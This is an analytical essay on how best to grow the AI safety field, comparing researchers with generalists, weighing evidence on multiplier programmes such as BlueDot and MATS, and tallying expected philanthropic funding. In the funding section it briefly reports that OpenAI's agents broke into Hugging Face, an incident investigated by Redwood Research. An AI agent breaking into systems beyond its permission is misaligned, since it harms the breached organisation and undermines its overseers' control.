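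Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Reversing the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs that answered different questions, and did better when it had more time to reason.

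But greater general ability doesn't guarantee better research judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks. The test has only 92 pairs, however, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

*TASTE* can't show that humans are right when they disagree with a model, because it treats whatever a confident human preferred as the correct answer. Nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web, so neither the raters nor the models may have been able to form a considered opinion. The low initial agreement between humans suggests that good research judgement is rare or hard to recognise, so one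 more researcher doesn't necessarily add more of it.

Models may be better at judging how to carry out a project than which project to choose. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (knowing what problem to work on) from tactical taste (knowing how to tackle it). Chen's agents needed only tactical taste, because people had already set the problem and the measure of success, whereas *TASTE* often requires judging which of two different problems is more worthwhile. That could explain why AI did well in Chen's study and badly in *TASTE*. *SoundnessBench* (2026) complicates this division, though, because it found that models are persistently too optimistic about whether a proposal's methods are sound.

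If agents keep getting better at tactics first, an additional researcher who mainly carries out other people's plans will increasingly compete with them. Agents are becoming good at the quick experiments that employers want Iterators to run. Connectors, who come up with new lines of research, may become more valuable, as employers told MATS they expected. An additional researcher who can tell which problems matter could direct many agents.

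### Whether generalist work will last longer

The April argument holds only if generalist work is harder to automate than research. There is much less evidence on this, and some of it suggests the opposite. At OpenAI, agents did better at communication and at monitoring experiments than at writing software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents had also taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. Helping researchers with routine problems is a typical support job, and it seems to be one of the first that agents have reduced.

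Agents are also improving at routine office work. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on the benchmark, compared with 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zapier, which designed the benchmark and tests models on it, sells software that automates work by connecting business applications. The score also isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, but nothing in it suggests that office tasks are beyond agents' abilities.

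Models still seem some way from fully replacing an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on messy real work than benchmarks and popular forecasts had suggested. Both are reasons to doubt that researcher or generalist jobs will disappear soon, but neither shows which will disappear first.

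Agents could also do some of a generalist's tasks, but probably can't do others yet. An agent could draft a job description, schedule the interviews and book travel. It would be harder to hand over deciding whom to trust with a new programme, or persuading a senior researcher to become a mentor. The April paper could be right about founders and programme managers who make strategic decisions every week, and wrong about junior operations staff who mostly do paperwork. Research also involves both judgement and execution, so automation might threaten junior work in both fields rather than research as a whole.

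### What cheaper research does to the comparison

People who expect AI to do much of the research draw opposite conclusions about whom the field needs. If agents produce many more results, somebody has to check them, decide which to use and get companies or governments to act on them. Some of this is generalist work, but checking a safety result usually requires a researcher. Help Net Security notes that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. If agents did 80% of the work on a project instantly, the project would go at most five times faster, because people would still have to do the other 20%. An hour of that remaining work would then matter much more than before, whether a researcher or a generalist did it.

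The CES model from earlier can make part of this disagreement precise. AI could make each human researcher more productive, or it could do research independently and so substitute for them. Suppose it doubles the field's total research input in one of these ways, while generalists' work stays the same. If AI makes each researcher A times as productive, it multiplies the ratio of a generalist's marginal product to a researcher's by A^((1−σ)/σ). If it instead works like additional researchers, the ratio rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ), just as it would if the number of humans doubled. With ten human researchers per generalist and the same weights as before:

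| Elasticity σ | Ratio without AI | AI makes each researcher twice as productive | AI does as much research as all the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

In this model, AI that replaces researchers always makes generalists relatively more valuable. AI that assists researchers does so only if the elasticity is below 1, meaning research is of little use without people to organise and apply it. If researchers can manage fairly well without generalists, AI assistance strengthens the case for hiring another researcher.

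AI may also change the elasticity, σ. A small research team without an operations person loses less research time if it can give its bookings, accounts and first drafts to an AI agent. This raises σ and weakens the case for a generalist at a ratio of ten to one. If AI automates generalist work faster than research, it could even reverse the results in the table.

Faster AI development also creates more safety work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. If new models created problems twice as quickly, automating half of today's safety research wouldn't leave human researchers with less to do. But they would need to spend more of their time on problems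 that agents can't yet recognise or measure, and a typical new researcher may not be able to do that without senior supervision, which is already scarce.

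## What one more generalist adds through other people's work

Generalists do little or no safety research themselves. They contribute by enabling other people's work, and the resulting gain is often called the multiplier effect. A generalist can free researchers' time, let an organisation grow, or bring new people into the field. Each kind of gain depends on different conditions, so a good argument for adding another recruiter may not support adding another operations manager.

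### Saving time, growing organisations and bringing people in

Suppose ten researchers each spend eight hours of a 40-hour week booking travel, screening applicants and writing reports for funders. An operations manager who takes on three-quarters of this work frees 60 hours a week for research. An eleventh researcher with the same chores would add only 32. In a team of five, the manager would free 30 hours and a sixth researcher would again add 32, so the two hires would be about equally useful. This fits what employers told MATS in 2024, when technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, but smaller ones didn't.

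The manager frees up time for people who were already good enough to hire. If the next available researcher is only half as productive as the team's current researchers, the manager is clearly the better hire, even in a team of five. The weaker the additional researchers are, the more valuable this kind of generalist is relative to them.

Some generalists also improve the research. 80,000 Hours points out that a skilled researcher who becomes a research manager can apply the same judgement to dozens of projects instead of one. In *Alumni outcomes*, published by the Cambridge fellowship ERA, a 2025 fellow says that advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows led to an effort to show a project called Deep Ignorance to people at leading AI companies. ERA chose which testimonials to publish, and the fellow credits several people, so it's hard to say how much the manager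 added.

A generalist can also help an organization grow. Suppose a nonprofit has the money for four more researchers, but its founder has no time to hire or manage them. A chief of staff who takes on that work lets all four start. If the four would otherwise have left AI safety, the field gains four researchers. If three of them would have worked on safety elsewhere, it gains one, plus whatever more the other three achieve in a better job.

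Something like this may be happening at MATS. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, says it accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022, but only 27% for the winter 2026 programme. If many of the rejected mentors would have supervised well, more staff could have run a bigger programme and put these scarce mentors to use, but extra staff would have changed little if most were unsuitable.

The gain from bringing people into the field is the hardest to measure. Suppose a programme manager runs a fellowship for 20 people and 15 of them later work on AI safety, but 12 of the 15 would have done so anyway. The fellowship has added three people, and if each stays for five years, the field gains 15 years of work. The fellowship's value depends on how much a typical newcomer achieves and on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and nobody can identify those fellows.

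### Bergal's case for capacity-building

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is mostly about bringing people in. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact.
2. This is true only if people can often be persuaded, and if the direct work given up isn't too valuable.
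3. Surveys and interviews suggest that deliberate efforts, many of them easy to carry out, have changed the careers of people who now do important work.
4. A programme or event can have a large effect without being exceptionally good, so many people could run one. (Writing and videos are riskier, because most reach few people.)
5. Many of the marginal hires at larger research and policy organisations could found a capacity-building organisation or help set the strategy of one as an early employee, and would have more impact if they did.

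Bergal names Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams among the employers she has in mind. Most of her evidence concerns the third step. For the fifth, she says she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity-building and that people could make various plausible cases, so she offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and capacity-building, and she eventually gave up the technical grants because capacity-building seemed several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks the difference has changed somewhat since then.

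The weakest step is from the evidence to the advice, because the evidence is about existing programmes, many of which succeeded, while the advice is for people who would have to start new programmes or join young ones. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that a lot of fieldbuilding projects started around the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, and that MATS is one of the few to have survived. People who judge fieldbuilding by MATS are therefore judging it by one of its best results. The average founder in 2022 presumably achieved far less, just as the average researcher achieves less than famous researchers do.

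Redwood Research is one of the organisations whose marginal hires Bergal thinks should consider leaving, and she asked two of its leaders for their views. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, didn't know how many of those hires could found or shape a capacity-building organisation, but thought that any who could should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two different approaches to getting more safety research done, and found it very unclear which had worked better. MATS looked at least competitive with Redwood to him, and he thought events had thoroughly discredited any rule of thumb against joining it early on.

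Shlegeris's answer doesn't establish how many people are in this group. If one marginal hire in twenty has the necessary ability, Bergal's advice is useful to a handful of people, but if half do, the field has misallocated much of its talent.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little capacity-building, but wanted researchers to spend more time on it because he sees it as complementary to research. This partly avoids the choice between careers. A researcher who spends one day a week mentoring or speaking at workshops gives up a fifth of their research time, keeps their knowledge of the field up to date, and can offer newcomers something a full-time organiser can't. Bergal herself notes that full-time students at Stanford started MATS. But someone still has to find the venue and choose the participants, so more part-time mentors might increase the need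 for full-time organisers.

### What people say influenced them

Bergal's main quantitative evidence is a survey her team ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. It asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at research, policy and capacity-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They wrote their answers without prompts and could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

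Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table gives the four most common answers, with MATS added for comparison:

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
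| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges problems with its sampling. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations, whose contacts are more likely than other people to credit capacity-building. Respondents also knew who was asking and may have had that funder's grantees in mind. These biases could be large. If a third of the respondents had come through funded organisations and all of them had named one, the overall rate would have been 60% even if only 40% of the other respondents had named one.

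The survey is also old. It mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was tiny and most people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Its figures of 2% for MATS and 25% for university groups therefore don't show how important either is now.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't show how many people the programmes added to the field. The survey covered people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it left out those who attended the same events and lost interest. Respondents may also name influences that were important but not necessary. For example, a student who was already determined to work on AI might truthfully name a university group that brought the decision forward by six months.

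The personal accounts Bergal collected are better on this point, although she chose whom to ask. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours had persuaded him to stop looking for certainty and find out more about AI safety, and he did a year of internships instead. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he met Apollo's first members. These strong claims about what would have happened otherwise show that programmes sometimes matter enormously, but they don't show how often this happens.

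### BlueDot's hundred careers

80,000 Hours has tried to estimate the multiplier effect of BlueDot Impact, which has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time roles in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot's team has seven members, so each has probably contributed more than they would have through direct work.

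The 10% is an assumption. In effect, it means that about one in ten of the 1,000 wouldn't have joined without BlueDot. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it left out future alumni, current alumni who will find jobs later, people who will leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who aren't on staff.

Comparing 100 careers with seven people also mixes up two units, because the seven didn't do it all in one year. If BlueDot had employed seven people for five years, it would have used 35 staff-years. That is probably too high, since BlueDot's *startup studio* gives the size of the team as five. A career's length matters as well, especially to people who expect AI to take over much of the work soon. With 35 staff-years, the results are:

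| Share of the 1,000 who wouldn't have joined otherwise | Additional careers | Years of work gained per staff-year, if each career lasts two years | If each lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 10% | 100 | 5.7 | 29 |
| 25% | 250 | 14 | 71 |

The conclusion holds even if the 10% is much too high. Even with two-year careers, BlueDot breaks even if just under 2% of the 1,000 joined because of it, provided that its staff would otherwise have been about as productive as the people they brought in. If the staff would have been three times as productive, the break-even share is about 5%.

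The table leaves out facilitators' time. If each group of eight students had one facilitator for 30 hours, teaching 7,000 students would have taken about 15 years of working time. Including that time would raise the total from 35 years to 50 and reduce the gains in the table by 30%. Some facilitators are AI safety researchers who could have spent those hours on research.

A bigger problem is that adding a person to the field may not add a job. Suppose 100 people joined because of BlueDot, but 80 of them took posts that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. The field would then gain only 20 people's work, as if BlueDot had influenced 2% of the 1,000 instead of 10%. If careers last two years, that work would barely make up for the staff's time, and would fall short once facilitators' time is included. The estimate therefore holds only if organisations had vacancies they couldn't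 otherwise have filled well, or money to create new posts.

The number of alumni in the field is also surprisingly high. They would make up half of the about 2,000 people who work full time on AI safety by BlueDot's own estimate, and nearly all of the about 1,100 in an independent count from September 2025. 80,000 Hours may define an AI safety role more broadly, but many people probably also take a BlueDot course after they have decided to enter the field or already have a job in it. As the course becomes more standard, its alumni's careers become weaker evidence of its effect.

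BlueDot now advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. That is higher than 1,000 in 7,000, or about 14%, but the two rates may not be comparable, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and some students don't finish. Neither rate accounts for graduates who would have found such a role without the course.

A funder would also want to know the cost per additional career. BlueDot says it has raised $34 million since 2022. If it had spent all of that to produce 100 additional careers, each would have cost $340,000. At 1%, or 10 careers, each would have cost $3.4 million. BlueDot has probably not spent everything, so the true costs are likely lower, but these figures exclude the new people's salaries.

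### How several programmes claim one career

Few people enter AI safety through a single programme. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* describes Jazon Szabo, who had already completed fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS and was also facilitating BlueDot courses. If Szabo goes on to an important job, all three fellowships will be able to list Szabo among their successful alumni. Adam Kaufman describes a similar path in one of the accounts Bergal collected. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, met Shlegeris on one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood and then took a job there. He thinks that he probably wouldn't have considered the work seriously without the community, that a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub probably got him the job, and that he wouldn't have taken it without interning at Redwood.

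All of those claims can be true at once. Suppose someone needs both a university group and a fellowship to enter the field. Each programme then has a counterfactual impact of one career, because the person would not have entered without it. Adding the two impacts gives two careers, although only one person has joined. If five programmes were all necessary, each could accurately report one career, for a total of five.

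Adding up counterfactual impacts can also give too low a total. If either of two fellowships would have been enough to start someone's career, removing one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though removing both would have prevented the career.

One solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It gives each programme the average of what it would add across every possible order in which the programmes could start. In both examples, each programme gets half a career and the total is one. This is a reasonable way to share credit among programmes that already exist, but it can mislead a funder who is deciding whether to keep one of them. Closing the fellowship loses a whole career if both steps are necessary, and nothing if either is enough.

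Adding up estimates like the one for BlueDot raises the same problem. If BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, university groups and MATS each claimed a tenth of the people they had reached, some people would be counted more than once, so the total wouldn't show how many people the field gained. The 2023 survey has this problem too, because each respondent could name four influences.

Even a single programme can help in several ways that are hard to separate. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of survey data from the programme, reports that 32 respondents said MATS improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their CVs, 24 valued the professional connections and 21 got a reference from a mentor. Only 13 mentioned individual support from MATS staff. Better skills probably help the field, but a better CV may only help a fellow beat other applicants. The respondents chose to answer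 the survey and were probably more engaged than most alumni.

### Kidd's case for founders

In November 2025, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* extended the multiplier argument to people who start organisations. He wrote it with ChatGPT and described it as a lot of hot takes with less evidence than he would like. It reports that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while the number of researchers at work was growing by only 1.25. The first version had put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5.

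Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growing 25% a year would make it only about six times larger. A tenfold increase would take growth of about 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase about 78%. He concludes that ordinary hiring won't be enough, and that the main constraints are shortages of training programmes and of people to found new organisations.

The figures don't establish that conclusion. Applications could grow faster than the number of working researchers because there are too few programmes or too few jobs, because more of the applicants are weak, or because the same people apply more often. Only the first explanation clearly supports more training programmes. More research organisations would help with a lack of jobs if someone would fund them and there was enough good work to do.

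Kidd thinks the field discourages founders in several ways. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. The cautious, theoretical people who are most likely to worry about AI are less likely to enjoy starting companies. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

He also answers the objection that the field has too few good ideas to keep more people busy. He argues that many existing research agendas could absorb them, and that if ideas are the bottleneck, somebody should found programmes to generate more. Another objection is that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. He replies that funders and later-stage programmes can keep their standards high, and he expects the field would achieve more overall even if the average quality of researchers fell.

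### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, supports more people founding organisations but found Kidd's arguments weak. Habryka first objected that a field can't simply attract lots of people and filter out the weak ones later. People who feel entitled to grants or jobs and don't get them start to undermine the filters, by learning what selectors look for or by pressing them to lower their standards. Funders then find it harder to recognise good applicants, even ones they would have recognised before. Habryka compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and good cars become hard to sell.

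Kidd replied that he had seen little such pressure at MATS, where standards had risen with every programme for four years. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved.

Habryka thought the falling acceptance rate showed the problem instead, since one would expect it to fall if applicants were getting better at gaming the process. He was sure the median participant had become worse, and said half of them couldn't explain by the end of a programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was wrong. He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical research towards experiments, and accepted that many mentors now cared more about fellows' ability to carry out research than about their knowledge of strategy.

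Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes gave each side some support. They guessed that quality had fallen slightly, and had met fellows in the later group who had apparently never thought much about existential risk. But they also said that most fellows were very concerned about it, and that the earlier group had included more very incompetent people. Kidd's measures and Habryka's impressions may both be accurate, since a programme can get better at finding skilled experimenters while getting worse at finding people who know which experiments matter. In that case, its multiplier depends on whether someone else can judge which experiments matter.

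Habryka's second objection was that founders need their own understanding of the problem. A bad company usually runs out of customers, but a bad AI safety nonprofit can survive for as long as funders like it, so its leaders need that understanding to notice when they are going wrong. Habryka thought the best way to develop and demonstrate it was to write publicly or learn from someone who does. He said that MATS suffered from having almost no strong researchers on its staff.

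Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, and that strong researchers should found research organisations. But he thought people could start training programmes, advocacy groups or product companies without research skills, and that people mostly learn to found organisations by doing it. Nanda, who has mentored for MATS, held a view closer to Habryka's. He struggled to think of any successful organisation without at least one highly experienced founder, and didn't want the field to loudly encourage junior people to found organisations. Kidd pointed out that Nanda had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most impactful mentors.

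This disagreement also matters for Bergal's advice. Her marginal hires already work at serious research or policy organisations, so they probably meet Nanda's standard more often than recent graduates who answer a general call for founders.

### When growth does harm

Habryka's third objection was that some growth makes the world worse. Habryka sees the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of AI safety founders, and thinks that sending safety researchers to leading AI companies has pressured many people to understate the danger. Habryka predicted that new founders would often build training environments, describe them as safety work and sell them to AI companies, which would mostly use them to make models more capable.

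Kidd's main examples are organisations such as Redwood, METR, Apollo and GovAI. He knew of only two start-ups from AI safety that sold training environments, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, hoping for a multiplier effect. The clearest change they made to anyone's career was to persuade someone with no interest in AI safety to work on it, but a few months later that person left a job outside machine learning to help OpenAI make its models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done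 more good than harm.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS reported that eight times as many of its alumni work in safety roles as in roles that advance AI's capabilities. The programme would do net harm if the average capabilities worker did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety worker did good. The commenter thought the harm was far smaller than that, and that one new safety researcher probably offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten was also plausible. Nobody has a good way to measure this, and people who think most safety research is useless would put the number much lower.

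Another commenter there suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but thought that if they did, capacity-building had probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka thought that was plausible but not obvious, because anyone who counts the costs so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. Bergal makes a similar argument, and adds that so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons that future programmes can do little to speed it up.

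A milder failure may be more common. One commenter told Kidd that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier one that turns out to be useless. A count of alumni in safety jobs would not detect this drift. The commenter accused MATS of dropping almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd said that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that the decision was difficult and informed by a committee that included experts in their fields. The commenter later regretted singling MATS out, called it the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across and said that it supported good research overall, but still thought people often overrate multipliers, particularly those of new organisations.

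### Recruiting for a field with too many juniors

The value of bringing people in can't be much higher than the value of what they go on to do. In a year, a fieldbuilder adds roughly

N × c × v

where N is the number of people who enter the field through the programme, c is the share who wouldn't have entered otherwise, and v is what one more such person adds. If the people are researchers, v is the marginal product of a researcher. Someone who argues that additional researchers bring small returns and that the field therefore needs more people to recruit and train researchers is relying on a low v in the first half of the argument and a high one in the second.

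In the earlier example of juniors and supervisors, an additional junior researcher adds 0.8 units a year if a senior researcher has room for one more, but only 0.1 if none does. If juniors are already waiting for supervisors, a recruiter who brings in three more adds 0.1 units for each, or 0.3 in total. A research manager who instead helps three senior researchers supervise one more junior each adds 0.7 for each junior, or 2.1 in total, because each junior produces 0.9 more than before and reduces the supervisor's own output by 0.2.

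| Additional generalist | Gain when all supervisors are full | Gain when supervisors have room |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter who brings in three juniors | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Research manager who makes room for three more juniors | 2.1 | 0 |

A field with too many unsupervised juniors should therefore benefit much more from research managers than from recruiters, and the reverse should be true of a field with idle supervisors. (The example ignores that a good research manager would also save supervisors some time in the second case.) MATS's interviews in 2025 suggest that supervisors are mostly at capacity.

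However, a low v doesn't refute Bergal's claim about marginal hires, because it reduces the value of both options. Someone who would add 0.1 units as a researcher still does three times as much good by recruiting three similar people. But the total gain is tiny, and funders would have to pay three more salaries. The comparison reverses if the person who leaves research is much better than the people they recruit. Someone who would produce one unit a year as a researcher loses most of their impact by instead recruiting three people who add 0.1 each.

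Exceptional recruits could still make the multiplier large. In the earlier Pareto example, an average member of the top 1% of researchers does 25 times as much as the average researcher, and the least productive does 0.3 times as much. If a programme recruited 99 of the least productive researchers and one from the top 1%, that one would do nearly half the group's work. Exceptional people may be the most likely to find the field without help, though Nanda almost didn't. 80,000 Hours thinks the most capable people may also be easier to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

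Recruits can also do something other than research. Of the nine people whose accounts Bergal published, only Nanda, Kaufman and Gabriel Wu were working mainly as researchers. The other six were two grantmakers, a video presenter, the founder of a conference, and the heads of Apollo and MATS. Kidd, for example, has a PhD in physics and was one of five participants in the MATS pilot. He sent the organisers suggestions for improving it, and they asked him to help run the next one. Bergal picked these nine because they seemed to be doing valuable work, and the April authors report that most research fellows never move into work other than research.

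Some programmes now try to recruit for other work directly. MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)* offers fellows help with founding a security company or an ambitious fieldbuilding project. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in fieldbuilding would come from finding more Amplifiers. If Amplifiers manage juniors, they add more when more juniors are waiting, so recruiting them makes most sense when so many are waiting that another junior would add almost nothing.

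A fieldbuilder who recruits other fieldbuilders, by contrast, has no effect outside the field until someone later in the chain does research, changes a policy or persuades an official. Bergal says newcomers often start doing useful work in less than a year, which is why short timelines don't worry her much. But if one fieldbuilder spent a year recruiting a second, the second spent a year recruiting a third, and the third spent a year recruiting a researcher, a chain that began today would produce its first researcher at the end of 2029.

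## How money becomes work, and what else may limit it

Most jobs in AI safety nonprofits, whether for researchers or generalists, depend on donors. The April authors expect donors to offer much more money soon, and fear that the field won't have enough people to use it. Whether that would make generalists more valuable depends on what slows the process of turning money into results.

### From a grant to a result

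Redwood Research is an example of funding that led to safety work. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. For that to happen, a grantmaker had to judge that Redwood deserved the money, managers had to build a team, researchers had to be able to do the work, and a company had to want it.

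| Stage | What it needs | Sign that it is the slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the grant | People who can judge projects and founders | Money and good applications wait for a decision |
| Building the team | Founders, managers and recruiters | Organisations have money for posts they can't fill |
| Doing the work | Researchers or advocates, and people to supervise them | Fully staffed teams produce little of use |
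| Getting the result adopted | Willing and competent officials or companies | Finished proposals and methods go unused |

Suppose donors offer $1 billion a year, grantmakers can assess $800 million of grants, and founders and managers can turn $500 million into working teams. Only $500 million becomes work. Hiring more grantmakers would not increase that amount unless they also recruited more founders. If there were enough founders and managers to use $900 million, grantmakers would become the limit, at $800 million.

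Signs of what limits the work can mislead, because decisions at each stage depend on the other stages. A grantmaker who doubts that a team can hire anyone will reject its application, so a shortage of managers can look like a shortage of good applications.

The whole process can also take years. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 fellows each. For someone who expects transformative AI by 2030, how quickly existing organisations could use a windfall therefore matters more than how many new ones it could create.

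### Money given and money forecast

The largest funders were already expecting to give much more in 2026, before any money arrived from Anthropic's share offering. The figures below come from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, and cover AI safety only:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
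| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

Together these funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure leaves out unpublished grants and the bulletin's compiler got Longview's 2026 figure by doubling its giving in the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to one another.

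The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion for the year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). But that covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience, which itself includes protecting young users and preparing for natural disease outbreaks.

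Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had about $21 billion left to give in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They are giving faster, but not only to AI safety. At the end of November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new money for global health that brought the total to $4.5 billion over three years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. That average is more than Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

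The money from Anthropic is mostly still a forecast. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports. Nearly all the proceeds went to Anthropic itself. Charities stand to gain from shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or promised:

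| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Holds 5% of the company's shares |
| Staff donations | $23 billion | Pledged |
| Anthropic's matching donations | $53 billion | Shares reserved |
| Seven co-founders' donations | $112 billion | They say they will give away 80% of their equity |

The first three values come from a TechCrunch estimate summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. All four values depend on the share price. Many staff can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

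Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. If a tenth of the $76 billion in staff and matching donations went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $760 million a year, less than half of what the largest funders expected to give in 2026. A third over five years would be about $5 billion a year, nearly three times what those funders expected to give.

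Other forecasts are even less specific. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which OpenAI hasn't yet done. In October, a philanthropy consultant said in Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that there was no hard evidence yet of billions being committed. The evidence has improved since Anthropic listed, because the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match its staff's pledges, but staff still have to carry out those pledges.

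### Whether there are too few grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised the estimate to 70 to 90. The funder bulletin's figures add up to about 109 staff, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, but probably include people who don't investigate grants.

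Asya Bergal's figures fit the lower estimate. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per person, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team was a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 grantmakers. For the organisation to give away $1 billion in 2026, each would have to grant about $30 million.

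Reports of what goes unfunded are better evidence of a shortage of grantmakers than a high ratio of money to grantmakers, since one person can approve a very large grant. Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have deserved money get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient Giving also closed a call for proposals on AI governance to free staff for other grantmaking. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend.

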